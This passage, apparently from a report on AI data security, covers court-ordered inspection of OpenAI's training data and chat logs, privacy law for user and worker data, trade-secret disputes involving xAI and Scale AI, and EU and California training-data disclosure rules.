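Preserved data is useful to the opposing party only if that party can examine it. The New York Times and other newspapers, which are suing OpenAI for copying their articles, needed to search the company's training data, but OpenAI didn't want to hand over copies. The two sides agreed on a procedure, which a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October 2024 (*Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol*, 2024).

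The newspapers' lawyers and experts can work in a secure room at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco or at another location OpenAI chooses. They must give five days' notice before an inspection, show government identification and sign a log. They can't bring in phones, cameras or storage devices. OpenAI supplies a laptop that can connect to the computer holding the data but not to unauthorised devices. Its staff may watch from outside the room to make sure nobody copies anything.

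The inspectors type their notes on a separate computer and may not copy training text into them. To request an excerpt, they save it in a special folder with its file name, location and line numbers. OpenAI has seven business days to produce the excerpt or object that the request is excessive. If the two sides can't agree, the newspapers can ask the court to decide. The excerpts remain confidential, and only lawyers and other approved people may see them. A *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets up a similar secure room for Microsoft's training data.

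These rules are much stricter than the public links that Scale AI used for its customers' instructions, but they protect text better than they protect a data recipe. Inspectors may write down file sizes, numbers of matches and similar statistics. An expert who noted the size of every folder could work out the proportions of the main sources without copying any text. OpenAI has to rely on the confidentiality agreement that each inspector signs, and on the expert not drawing on the figures when advising anyone else.

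The arrangement has also been slow and bitter. In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), the newspapers complain of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They also say that OpenAI's engineers erased all the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines, and that the newspapers then spent three months negotiating searches for OpenAI to run itself. OpenAI told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently, but the newspapers now allege that it had already searched for their articles several times.

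These are one side's allegations, and much of the testimony behind them is not visible in the public version of the filing. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Whoever is right, a developer that can search its corpus by source has a security advantage in such a dispute, because it can answer many of the questions itself and fewer outsiders need to see the data.

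### The price of a list of sources

OpenAI also had to give the newspapers a directory of the training data before each inspection. Such a directory is a very small file, but it could be one of the most sensitive documents a developer has, because copyright owners can use it to find out whether they have a claim.

Suppose a leaked list names 10,000 books that a developer copied without permission, all of them registered with the US Copyright Office in time for the owners to claim statutory damages. At the $3,000 per work that Anthropic paid, the developer would face claims of

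10,000 × $3,000 = $30 million.

A rival might have only mild interest in the same list, but if the owners went to court and won, damages for 10,000 works would total $7.5 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per work. At the maximum for wilful infringement, they would total $1.5 billion. That maximum is $150,000 per work, according to Judge Stein's opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein reverses Magistrate Judge's ruling on OpenAI's attorney-client privilege* (2026).

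Developers have an unfortunate reason to keep poor records, because these can make it harder to certify a class action against them. The plaintiffs in Bartz could identify their books partly because the files came with standard book numbers, which could be matched to copyright registrations. The judge refused to certify a similar class for Books3, another pirated collection, because its records were too poor to identify titles and authors reliably. But a developer with poor records can't show which of its models were not trained on a disputed collection, something Anthropic claimed to know, and it can't be confident that it has deleted the whole collection. If it destroys records once a lawsuit is likely, it also risks penalties for destroying evidence.

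A developer can instead keep the list and limit who sees it, although courts, and laws that require public summaries of training content, restrict how much it can hide. The administrator of the Bartz settlement does not publish the full list of works, but anyone can look up an author or title on a website. A developer could similarly let its engineers check whether they may use a particular source, without letting them download the whole list.

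### A corpus that is 2% licensed news

Suppose a developer has a corpus of one trillion tokens, and 2% of it is news under a licence that requires stricter protection than the developer gives the rest. At 4 bytes per token, the corpus takes up 4 terabytes and the news 80 gigabytes, or about 20 million articles of 1,000 tokens each.

The developer could raise the whole corpus to the stricter level, following the high-water mark rule, under which a mixed collection takes the level of its most sensitive part. Or it could store the news separately under the stricter controls and leave the other 98% where it is.

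Suppose that 200 people work with the corpus but only 10 of them need to read the news, and that the stricter controls take up two hours a week for each person who works under them. Suppose also that an intruder has a 0.05% chance each year of taking over any one account, independently of the others. With 200 accounts, the chance that an intruder takes over at least one in a year is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or just under 10%.

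| | Whole corpus at the stricter level | News stored apart |
|---|---|---|
| Data under strict controls | 4 terabytes | 80 gigabytes |
| People working under them | 200 | 10 |
| Working time lost each week | 400 hours | 20 hours |
| Yearly chance that an intruder gets the news through someone's account | About 10% | About 0.5% |
| Packed sequences to edit when the licence ends | 17 million | 1.25 million |

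The last row assumes that a developer that stores news articles separately also packs them only with each other. The articles then fill 2% of the 62.5 million sequences instead of appearing in 28% of them. The training software can still shuffle the sequences, so news appears throughout training.

Storing the news articles separately saves 380 working hours a week. Even if engineers needed 3,000 hours to build the separate system, the savings would recover that time in about eight weeks. The engineers would have to adapt a few steps that compare documents across the whole corpus. To remove duplicates, for example, the strict system could compare the articles with fingerprints of the ordinary documents and return only a list of documents to drop. The training machines would need access to both stores through an account that no employee uses for other work, and they should not write samples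 of the text to their logs.

A separate store is a more convenient target for a thief. At 1 gigabit per second, copying its 80 gigabytes takes about 11 minutes, compared with nearly nine hours for the full corpus, and the thief doesn't have to search the corpus for the news content. In this example, the benefit of cutting the number of people with access from 200 to 10 outweighs this added risk, but the developer should set its alarms to detect transfers much smaller than the full corpus.

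Protecting the whole corpus at the stricter level makes more sense if its value to rivals already justifies that level. Storing the news separately then saves no working time, though it still reduces the number of people who can read the news and makes deletion easier. A developer with fifty licences probably shouldn't build fifty separate stores. It could group licences with similar terms and label each document with its supplier and expiry date. If the news arrived years ago without labels and nobody can reliably identify it now, the developer has to treat the whole corpus as licensed until someone has traced the articles.

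## What does privacy law require for user and worker data?

Privacy law requires a company to protect a customer's questions about a divorce or a copy of an annotator's passport, even though a rival developer may have no use for them, because a leak would mainly harm the customer and the annotator. The law therefore covers files that a training team might otherwise treat as worthless, such as discarded conversations and old interview recordings.

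| Material | Personal data it can contain | People at risk |
|---|---|---|
| User conversations | Names, health questions, work documents, pasted passwords | The user and anyone the user mentions |
| Feedback ratings | The rating and the conversation it refers to | The same people |
| Workplace records bought from companies | Emails, chat messages, project tickets | Staff, former staff and customers |
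| Annotators' files | Identity documents, recorded interviews, face and voice data, screenshots | Annotators, and anyone whose messages were on the screen |

Developers usually keep the conversation along with a user's thumbs-down, because they learn little from the rating alone. Screenshots have the least predictable contents. A vendor may record contractors' screens to check their hours, and one image could show both a contractor's bank balance and a developer's confidential grading rules.

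### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people in it. It defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, so a conversation can be personal data even if it doesn't include a name.

Suppose a woman in Lyon asks a chatbot whether her antidepressants will affect her new job at a bakery, which she names. Before training on the conversation, the developer needs a legal basis under the GDPR, such as her consent, and the law allows fewer grounds for using health data than for most other kinds. Purpose limitation means that the developer must tell her what it will use the data for and may not later use it for something incompatible. Minimisation means that it may keep only what it needs for that purpose. A model can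 learn to answer questions about medication without the bakery's name or her account number. Storage limitation means that the developer may not keep her data in identifiable form longer than necessary. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so each company must choose one and be able to justify it.

Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk. The company must weigh the available technology and its cost against the likelihood and seriousness of harm to people. The article mentions encryption, regular testing and pseudonymisation, which means replacing identifiers with codes and guarding the key separately. Ten thousand conversations about mental health may need stronger protection than a million requests to fix code, even if the code requests would be worth far more to a rival.

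After a breach of personal data, the company responsible for the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. A vendor that handles data on a developer's behalf must tell the developer about a breach without undue delay. Under European regulators' guidance, the developer becomes aware when the vendor tells it. If a vendor finds a breach at 9 a.m. on Monday and tells the developer at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, the developer has until 9 a.m. on Saturday to notify the regulator. The developer may send the regulator the details in stages. If the risk to people is high, the developer must also tell them directly, unless encryption or a similar measure makes the data unreadable to the thief.

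The woman in Lyon can also ask for erasure. The developer normally has one month to respond, and can take up to two more for complex requests. By the time she asks, her words may be in the original log, a cleaned copy, a batch for annotators and a packed training file. To find them all, the developer needs a label that links each copy to her account. That label also makes the copies easier to trace to her. If the developer removes it, a thief learns less, but the developer may no longer be able to find her conversation. Under the GDPR, a company need not keep identifying details solely to answer such requests.

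Fines for breaking the basic principles or ignoring people's rights can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for failing to secure data or give notice of a breach is €10 million or 2%.

### When the weights count as personal data

Deleting a user's conversation from every file does not change a model already trained on it. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered whether a model can itself be personal data and concluded that trained models are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance is insignificant both that someone could extract training data about individuals from it and that queries would produce such data. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely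 to use to obtain that data.

Hamburg's privacy regulator had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model does not store personal data because training breaks text into fragments and turns them into numbers. This description of the storage format is accurate, but extraction experiments have since recovered recognisable training examples from those numbers, which supports the Board's case-by-case test.

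Under the opinion, regulators may also judge a public model differently from one that only employees can use, so a theft could change the legal position of the weights. A thief can remove output filters and use the extraction method of Barbero and colleagues, which closed chat services normally block. If the model contains personal data, Article 32 applies to the weights, and their theft may be a notifiable breach.

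If a company unlawfully trained a model on personal data, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or the whole model. If the company can show that the finished model is anonymous, the GDPR does not cover later use of the model, although the training may still have been illegal.

Two later developments could narrow these duties. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data is not always personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify the people in it, though it may still be personal data for the company that holds the key. An annotation vendor could benefit from this ruling, but only if the conversations themselves don't reveal who wrote them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, which would extend the deadline for notifying regulators of a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require notice only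 for high-risk breaches. It would also confirm that developers can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" to train AI. European regulators objected to the proposal's narrower definition of personal data. Developers still have to plan for the 72-hour deadline until a change takes effect.

### The main American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, so the rules depend on the state and the kind of data. The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents the right to make a business delete their data or stop selling it. Businesses must disclose how long they keep each kind of data, or how they decide. The Act also protects workers and contractors. Since 2025, its text has specified that AI systems capable of outputting personal information can contain it.

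Californians can sue if poor security lets a thief take certain unencrypted data, such as names with passport numbers. Damages run from $107 to $799 per person per incident, at the rates set in 2025, or more if the person can prove a larger loss. If all 40,000 people in one complaint against Mercor were Californians and won, the total would be

40,000 × $107 ≈ $4.3 million to 40,000 × $799 ≈ $32 million.

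Many of them presumably live elsewhere, so the real exposure under this law would be lower.

A federal law called HIPAA sets rules for health data. A hospital generally needs patients' written authorisation before giving an AI developer identifiable records for training. It doesn't need authorisation if it removes 18 types of identifier and doesn't know that what remains would identify someone, or if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. HIPAA covers healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it doesn't usually protect someone who types their symptoms into a consumer chatbot.

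Illinois has the best-known biometric law. A company must get written consent before it collects a face scan or voiceprint, and it must publish a retention schedule. It must destroy the data once the data has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The law may not cover a video interview alone, but it could apply if software measures the applicant's face to confirm their identity.

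The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to delete models as well as data. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from its users' pictures. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms that used data collected from children without their parents' permission. Those models were small, but the same order against the developer of a large language model could mean repeating all of pretraining. A few poorly documented conversations could therefore put a very expensive model at risk.

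#### Transfers to countries of concern

The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data took effect in April 2025. It names six countries of concern, including China and Russia, and applies once a company's deals over 12 months involve data on enough Americans. The threshold is more than 100 people for human genomic data, 1,000 for biometric identifiers, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for linked identifiers such as names with device numbers.

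The rule bans American companies from selling or licensing such data to buyers linked to those countries. A company may give anyone linked to those countries access to the data through employment, vendor or investment deals only if it meets federal security requirements. A vendor could therefore break the rule by letting annotators it employs in China read medical conversations from 20,000 Americans without those protections. The rule would not normally cover a vendor that sells coding tasks to Alibaba, because the tasks contain no personal data.

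Removing names doesn't exempt the data. The rule applies even to encrypted and anonymised records, which makes it much stricter on this point than the others:

| Rule | Does removing identifiers end the duty? |
|---|---|
| GDPR | Only if nobody can realistically identify the person |
| California's privacy act | Yes, if the company also commits not to re-identify people and binds recipients to the same promise |
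| HIPAA | Yes, after removal of the 18 types or an expert's finding of very small risk |
| Justice Department rule | No, if the data is of a covered type and above the threshold |

### What developers promise their users

A company's own terms can impose tighter limits than the law, and breaking a published promise can itself be a deceptive practice under American law. At the end of 2025, the main terms for three large developers were:

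| Service | Training on consumer conversations | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's Claude | Yes, if the user leaves the training setting on | Up to five years with training on; a 30-day period otherwise |
| Google's Gemini | Yes, while the activity setting is on | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours with the setting off |

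All three companies said that, by default, they did not train on conversations from their main paid business services. They made exceptions to the shorter retention periods for consumers. Google kept conversations that human reviewers had seen for up to three years, even if the user deleted their activity, and Anthropic kept conversations that its safety systems had flagged for up to two years. OpenAI said that if a user who had opted out of training gave feedback on an answer, it might train on the whole conversation.

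A developer that trains on conversations therefore needs to record the terms under which it collected each one. If it applied one deletion date to all of them, it would break some of these promises or delete data it could lawfully keep.

### The order for 20 million ChatGPT logs

Courts can override a retention period or give outsiders access to stored conversations. In their copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times and other publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to see how often it had reproduced their articles. They provisionally accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the 20 million were a random sample of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024 and included no business or developer accounts.

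OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, offering instead to search for conversations that might contain the publishers' text and hand over only those. OpenAI (2025) told District Judge Sidney Stein that federal district courts had rarely, if ever, forced a company to hand over so much private information about people. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) describes the conversations OpenAI would have handed over under its rejected proposal as "cherry-picked". OpenAI was right that most of these users had nothing to do with the case, but its proposal would have made the publishers rely on OpenAI's search.

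Stein's reasoning matters to any company that stores chats. He found that users had a weaker privacy interest than people who had been wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. Removing identifying details also supported disclosure.

That removal went badly at first. As the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* recounts, OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with over 19 billion redactions, made by an AI tool. Across 20 million conversations, the average is

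(19 × 10⁹) ÷ (20 × 10⁶) = 950 redactions per conversation.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the end of fact-finding. The publishers complain that this version still hid some of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches.

In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs came from two existing collections, of 78 million and 10 million. The publishers say OpenAI had assembled and de-identified the larger one by June 2023 for internal tests. In May 2026 OpenAI told them that this dataset had been on a machine open to their inspectors since April 2025. The publishers accuse OpenAI of hiding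 it. If OpenAI's lawyers had instead lost track of it, that would also be a serious failure, because a company can't apply a retention limit to a copy it has forgotten.

The publishers also say that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang ordered it in May 2025 to preserve them, and that it replaced about a tenth of the agreed sample. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, including a ban on OpenAI relying on the sample. O'Brien and Noveck quote OpenAI's reply that the allegations are "blatantly false", and MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) reports that it opposed the motion in August. On 2 November the wider case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

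The conversations have not become public. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data, and the publishers' lawyers must keep what they see confidential. But more people can now read the conversations than when the users wrote them. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, privacy lecturer Ryan Kriger argues that a company that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". That criticism is fair for the collections OpenAI assembled for its own research, but it goes too far for a service that has to show users their past chats.

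### The Mercor workers' lawsuits

Data vendors hold unusually intimate records of the people they hire. Contractors filed at least seven class actions within weeks of the breach at Mercor. They allege that it exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers, according to a news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Some of the complaints concern Mercor's conduct before the breach, including an allegation that it shared applicants' background checks with partners in violation of federal rules. Mercor "strongly" disputes the claims, according to The Jerusalem Post.

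The number of people affected is uncertain. Claim Depot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data* reports that the 40,000 figure comes from a complaint that Lisa Gill, a Hawaii resident, filed on 1 April. SC Media cites another case that puts the class at "at least 100". That is probably not a competing estimate, because many class actions in federal court need at least 100 members. The workers in that case claim negligence, breach of an implied contract and unfair competition, among other things, and want compensation for the cost of guarding against identity theft.

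Some of these cases may never reach a jury. ClaimsHero, which is recruiting claimants, says Mercor's agreement with its workers requires private arbitration, so ClaimsHero and its partner firms are bringing individual claims in a mass arbitration campaign instead of a class action.

 

Protecting secrets can create privacy risks. A vendor that takes screenshots of contractors' screens may catch someone copying a developer's tasks, but it also builds a large collection of private images. It could reduce the risk by recording only the window that contains the task and deleting the images once it has approved the work.

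### The trade in failed startups' messages

Developers use workplace records to build simulated offices, and companies that are closing have years of them to sell. Anna Tong reported on this trade in Forbes on 16 April 2026, in an article that QOSHE reposted as *AI’s New Training Data* (2026). It describes Shanna Johnson, who ran the transcription company cielo24. When the company closed, she sold 13 years of Slack messages, project tickets and emails as AI training data for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to the passage in beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*.

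SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, arranged the sale. Index.vn, summarising Forbes, reports that SimpleClosure handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per startup. That implies a total of roughly $1 million to $10 million, although cielo24's price was above the stated range. SimpleClosure says it processes the records to remove personally identifiable information.

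The employees who wrote the messages may never learn of the sale. If the GDPR applies, the buyer needs its own legal basis and generally has to inform the people in the records, unless that would take disproportionate effort. Erasure is also harder to arrange once the employer has dissolved and no one from the company can identify who wrote each message. A developer that buys such an archive should therefore get proof of what the seller told its staff, and a contact who will remain available to handle complaints.

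### Why removing names is not enough

A combination of ordinary details in a message can identify its writer. Thousands of people work in bakeries in Lyon, but few of them started last month, take a particular medicine and also have a sister in Quebec.

Language models have made it much easier to search for such combinations. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tried to match pseudonymous accounts to other profiles of the same people. In one test, they linked users of the forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. Their system used a model to extract identifying details from each person's writing, searched for profiles with similar details, and had a model compare the best candidates. Across their tests, it found up to 68% of the true matches while 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none at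 that precision.

At those rates, a thief with 1,000 accounts that each had a true match would propose about 756 matches (680 ÷ 0.9), of which 680 would be correct and about 76 wrong. The wrong matches could also do harm if the thief tried to blackmail the wrong person. The forum test may overstate the danger to chatbot users, because the researchers could check matches only for people who had publicly linked their two profiles, and such people may reveal more about themselves than others do.

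Conversations with a chatbot can be just as revealing. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) examined interviews that Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. Li used widely available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific research papers, and in some cases to an individual.

Some methods of cleaning data preserve the links that such a search needs. For example, Ooak's simulated offices use consistent substitute names, so if one ticket reveals who "Employee 14" is, the thief can read all of that person's messages. Using a new name each time would prevent this but spoil the simulation. OpenAI's 19 billion redactions are an extreme example of the same trade-off. De-identified conversations and office records therefore still need access controls, even where the law no longer treats them as personal data.

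### The cost of deleting sooner

Short retention protects users because a thief cannot steal data the developer has deleted. Suppose a developer collects one million conversations a day, at 10 kilobytes each. With a 30-day limit, it holds 30 million conversations, or 300 gigabytes. With a five-year limit, it eventually holds about 1.8 billion, or 18 terabytes. A single breach could then expose about 60 times as many conversations.

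A developer that deletes old conversations loses its record of which requests earlier models failed to handle, and can no longer use those conversations to test whether a new model has improved. When Anthropic introduced its five-year retention period in 2025, it pointed out that models take a long time to develop, so data collected today may go into a model released years later.

But the oldest conversations are probably the least useful, since users' requests and models' mistakes both change. Suppose a conversation's training value halves every six months. The share of an archive's long-run value that a developer keeps with a limit of *T* months is

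1 − 2^(−*T*/6).

If the value of stored conversations halves every six months, a 30-day retention limit keeps about 11% of it, a one-year limit keeps 75%, and a five-year limit keeps 99.9%. Moving from five years to one would then cut the number of stored conversations by four-fifths and their value by a quarter. If the value halved only every two years, the one-year limit would keep about 29% and the five-year limit 82%, so a developer should measure how quickly its own data ages before choosing a limit.

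A developer can also delete user conversations after recording what they revealed about its model's weaknesses. For example, it can note that the model failed on questions about drug interactions, write new questions of the same kind, and check that they repeat no user's details. The new questions may be worth more to a rival than the original chats, because someone has already worked out what they test, but leaking them would not expose the users whose chats prompted them.

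## How does secrecy fit with trade-secret law and disclosure duties?

Privacy law does not cover test questions that contain no personal data. The main legal protection for such material is trade-secret law, which applies only while the material stays secret. But the European Union and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has argued in court that the California law destroys its trade secrets.

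### The legal test

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The information must also be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive sets almost the same conditions, and explicitly covers a collection of public parts as long as their exact selection and arrangement are not public.

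Both laws allow a rival to make the same discovery independently or work it out from a product it obtained lawfully. A rival that infers a developer's grading rules from a chatbot's answers probably hasn't violated trade-secret law, though it may have broken the chatbot's terms of use.

| Asset | What can be secret | Why secrecy makes it valuable | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | The selection, proportions and cleaning methods, even if every page is public | Rivals would have to repeat the experiments behind it | It closely matches an open corpus |
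| Preference dataset | The comparisons and the annotators' instructions | Rivals would have to pay for their own, and cannot see where the model fails | A vendor put the files on public links |
| Grader | Hidden tests, rubrics and repairs | Rivals would have to find the same loopholes themselves | The tests came from a public code project |

A developer's strongest trade-secret claim over a training corpus is usually to how it built the corpus. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI claims as trade secrets the sources and sizes of its datasets and the methods it used to clean them. It cites an earlier ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret. It also notes that courts have ordered AI training data kept confidential during lawsuits, but this is weaker support because a judge can protect a document without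 deciding whether it is a trade secret.

If a vendor sells one grader to four labs and all of them promise to keep it confidential, the grader can still be a trade secret, but it is probably the vendor's. American law also lets a licensee of a trade secret sue over its theft, so a lab should settle in the contract who will act if the grader leaks.

### How an owner can lose protection

The third condition depends on the owner's conduct, so a developer can lose protection for material that rivals would value highly. xAI lists confidentiality agreements for all staff, storage locations known only to those who need them, access limited by role and by time, security alerts and simulated breaches. An owner's measures only have to be reasonable, and one successful intrusion doesn't prove that they were unreasonable. But a court can look at what a company does as well as its written policies. If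 a company set time limits on access but people kept theirs for years after a project ended, a defendant would argue that its measures weren't reasonable.

Vendors can also weaken a customer's trade-secret claim. Scale AI left manuals on public links even though Google had marked them confidential. The marking counts in Google's favour, but a defendant would reply that nobody could list the people who had read the manuals. The result might depend on whether Google had required access controls and checked that Scale AI used them.

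The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, that an owner who shares a trade secret with people who have no duty to protect it loses the property right. A developer therefore needs a written duty of confidentiality at every step from vendor to contractor to subcontractor. A step is easier to miss when an order passes through many subcontractors, like the one Huxiu described in China.

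Theft alone does not end trade-secret protection. If Lapsus$ sold a developer's grading rules to one buyer, the rules would still be secret from everyone else, and the developer could sue the buyer if it could identify them. If the gang posted the rules online, they could become generally known within days. A rival that later took them from a public dataset, with no reason to suspect theft, might not be liable.

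### Why xAI lost to OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, after eight of its employees had allegedly left for OpenAI in quick succession. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by a law firm, sets out the main accusations. xAI alleged that an engineer, Xuechen Li, uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code and internal materials to a personal device.

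The final version of the case was narrower and concerned reinforcement-learning know-how. According to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026), xAI alleged that OpenAI was behind in techniques that Li understood, and that OpenAI sought xAI's secrets through a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting. OpenAI had denied in its *Notice of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the presentation happened.

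Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 with permission to amend it, then dismissed it permanently on 15 June. To win, xAI had to show that OpenAI itself had improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, or induced someone else to do so. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes Lin's February finding that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI had shown that several people left at about the same time, dealt with the same recruiter over the encrypted app Signal and downloaded files while negotiating. It had not alleged that OpenAI received the files or made a job offer conditional on getting them.

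A court order that xAI had won early on also hurt its case. The order barred Li from working at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI then withdrew the job offer. Because Li never started at OpenAI, xAI could not argue that the company had benefited from Li's work. Fraiture did join OpenAI but, by xAI's own account, had deleted the code first.

In June, Judge Lin found that asking candidates about their previous work is routine. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), xAI also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. The dismissal did not settle whether xAI's material was a trade secret or whether Li took it. xAI's separate case against Li, who denies wrongdoing, was still active that month.

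The case shows how little California law protects a recipe that an engineer remembers. Some American states let a company argue that a former employee in a similar job will inevitably use its secrets. California rejects this argument because it would in effect ban employees from joining a competitor. The old employer has to show that the new one actually acquired or used the secret, or that someone disclosed it.

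### Proving that a model used stolen data

xAI would have found use hard to prove even if the case had continued. Beck Reed Riden compare it with a 2019 dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide. An expert testified that AllRide could not have developed its technology independently in the ten weeks after a WeRide employee left. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. AI developers release better models so often that a sudden improvement would be much weaker evidence.

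Stolen training text could be easier to trace than stolen code, because models memorise some of the text they are trained on. A developer could hide a few invented facts in its private demonstrations and later test whether a rival's model repeats them. A thief would have trouble removing these facts because, unlike canary strings, they don't look out of place.

This would not work for graders, because a model cannot repeat hidden tests it never saw. A well-repaired grader may have the strongest claim to be a trade secret and still be one of the hardest assets to trace if stolen. To trace it, the owner would probably need the thief's internal files, and xAI's case ended before it reached that stage.

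### Scale AI against Mercor

Scale AI's suit against Mercor, filed on 3 September 2025, alleges a closer link between the employee and the rival company. The employee is Eugene Ling, Scale's former head of engagement management, according to Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Sues Rival Startup Mercor, Alleging Secrets Theft* (2025). Scale alleges that Ling downloaded customer strategy documents and other files to a personal Google Drive while in contact with Mercor, and that he met Mercor's chief executive while still working at Scale.

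Mercor's co-founder Surya Midha answered that Ling had old documents in a personal drive, and that Mercor had never opened them and had offered to have Ling destroy them. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) reports that Scale objected that this would destroy evidence. Scale wants damages, the return of the documents and an order that stops Mercor from using them, according to Gizmodo. No decision appears to have been published, and Law360's *Scale AI, Inc. v. Mercor.io Corporation et al* (2025) lists only a report of the filing.

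If the meetings took place as Scale describes, they would help show that Mercor encouraged the copying, which xAI could not show about OpenAI. Scale would still have to prove that Mercor encouraged it, or that Mercor acquired or used the documents. Customer strategy documents might also reveal which data each AI developer wanted. That information belongs partly to Scale's customers, who have to rely on Scale to defend it.

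### What the EU and California make developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. The European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

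California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since January 2022. Each summary must address 12 topics. The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

| Subject | EU template | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of large public datasets, and of the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) | Sources or owners of the datasets |
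| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences from rights holders, and for which kinds of content | Whether it bought or licensed datasets |
| Size | A broad range for each kind of content | Number of data points; ranges allowed for changing datasets |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data |

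The EU template uses very wide size ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's mixture of about 6 trillion tokens would fall in the same range as a corpus a thousand times smaller. Neither law expressly requires developers to disclose source proportions, classifier thresholds or the results of data experiments, the parts of a recipe that save a rival the most work.

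The list of domains in the EU summary is more revealing. A developer that crawled 5 million domains would have to name 500,000 of them. A competitor could compare the names with its own crawl and visit the sites it had missed, but it would not learn how much of each site the developer kept after filtering.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025 and published a brief summary of its training data the next day. It argues that the law takes its property without compensation, forces it to speak and is too vague. Its main commercial argument is that competitors who learned its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. It gives the example of legal text, where most developers might use court websites and a few might find better material in less obvious places.

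Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend the California law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and it had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI's free-speech claim would succeed, but that was not enough to block the law at this stage.

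A company has some reason to be vague in a public complaint, since describing a secret precisely would give it away. But it can ask the court to seal the details, so this only partly excuses how general xAI's complaint is.

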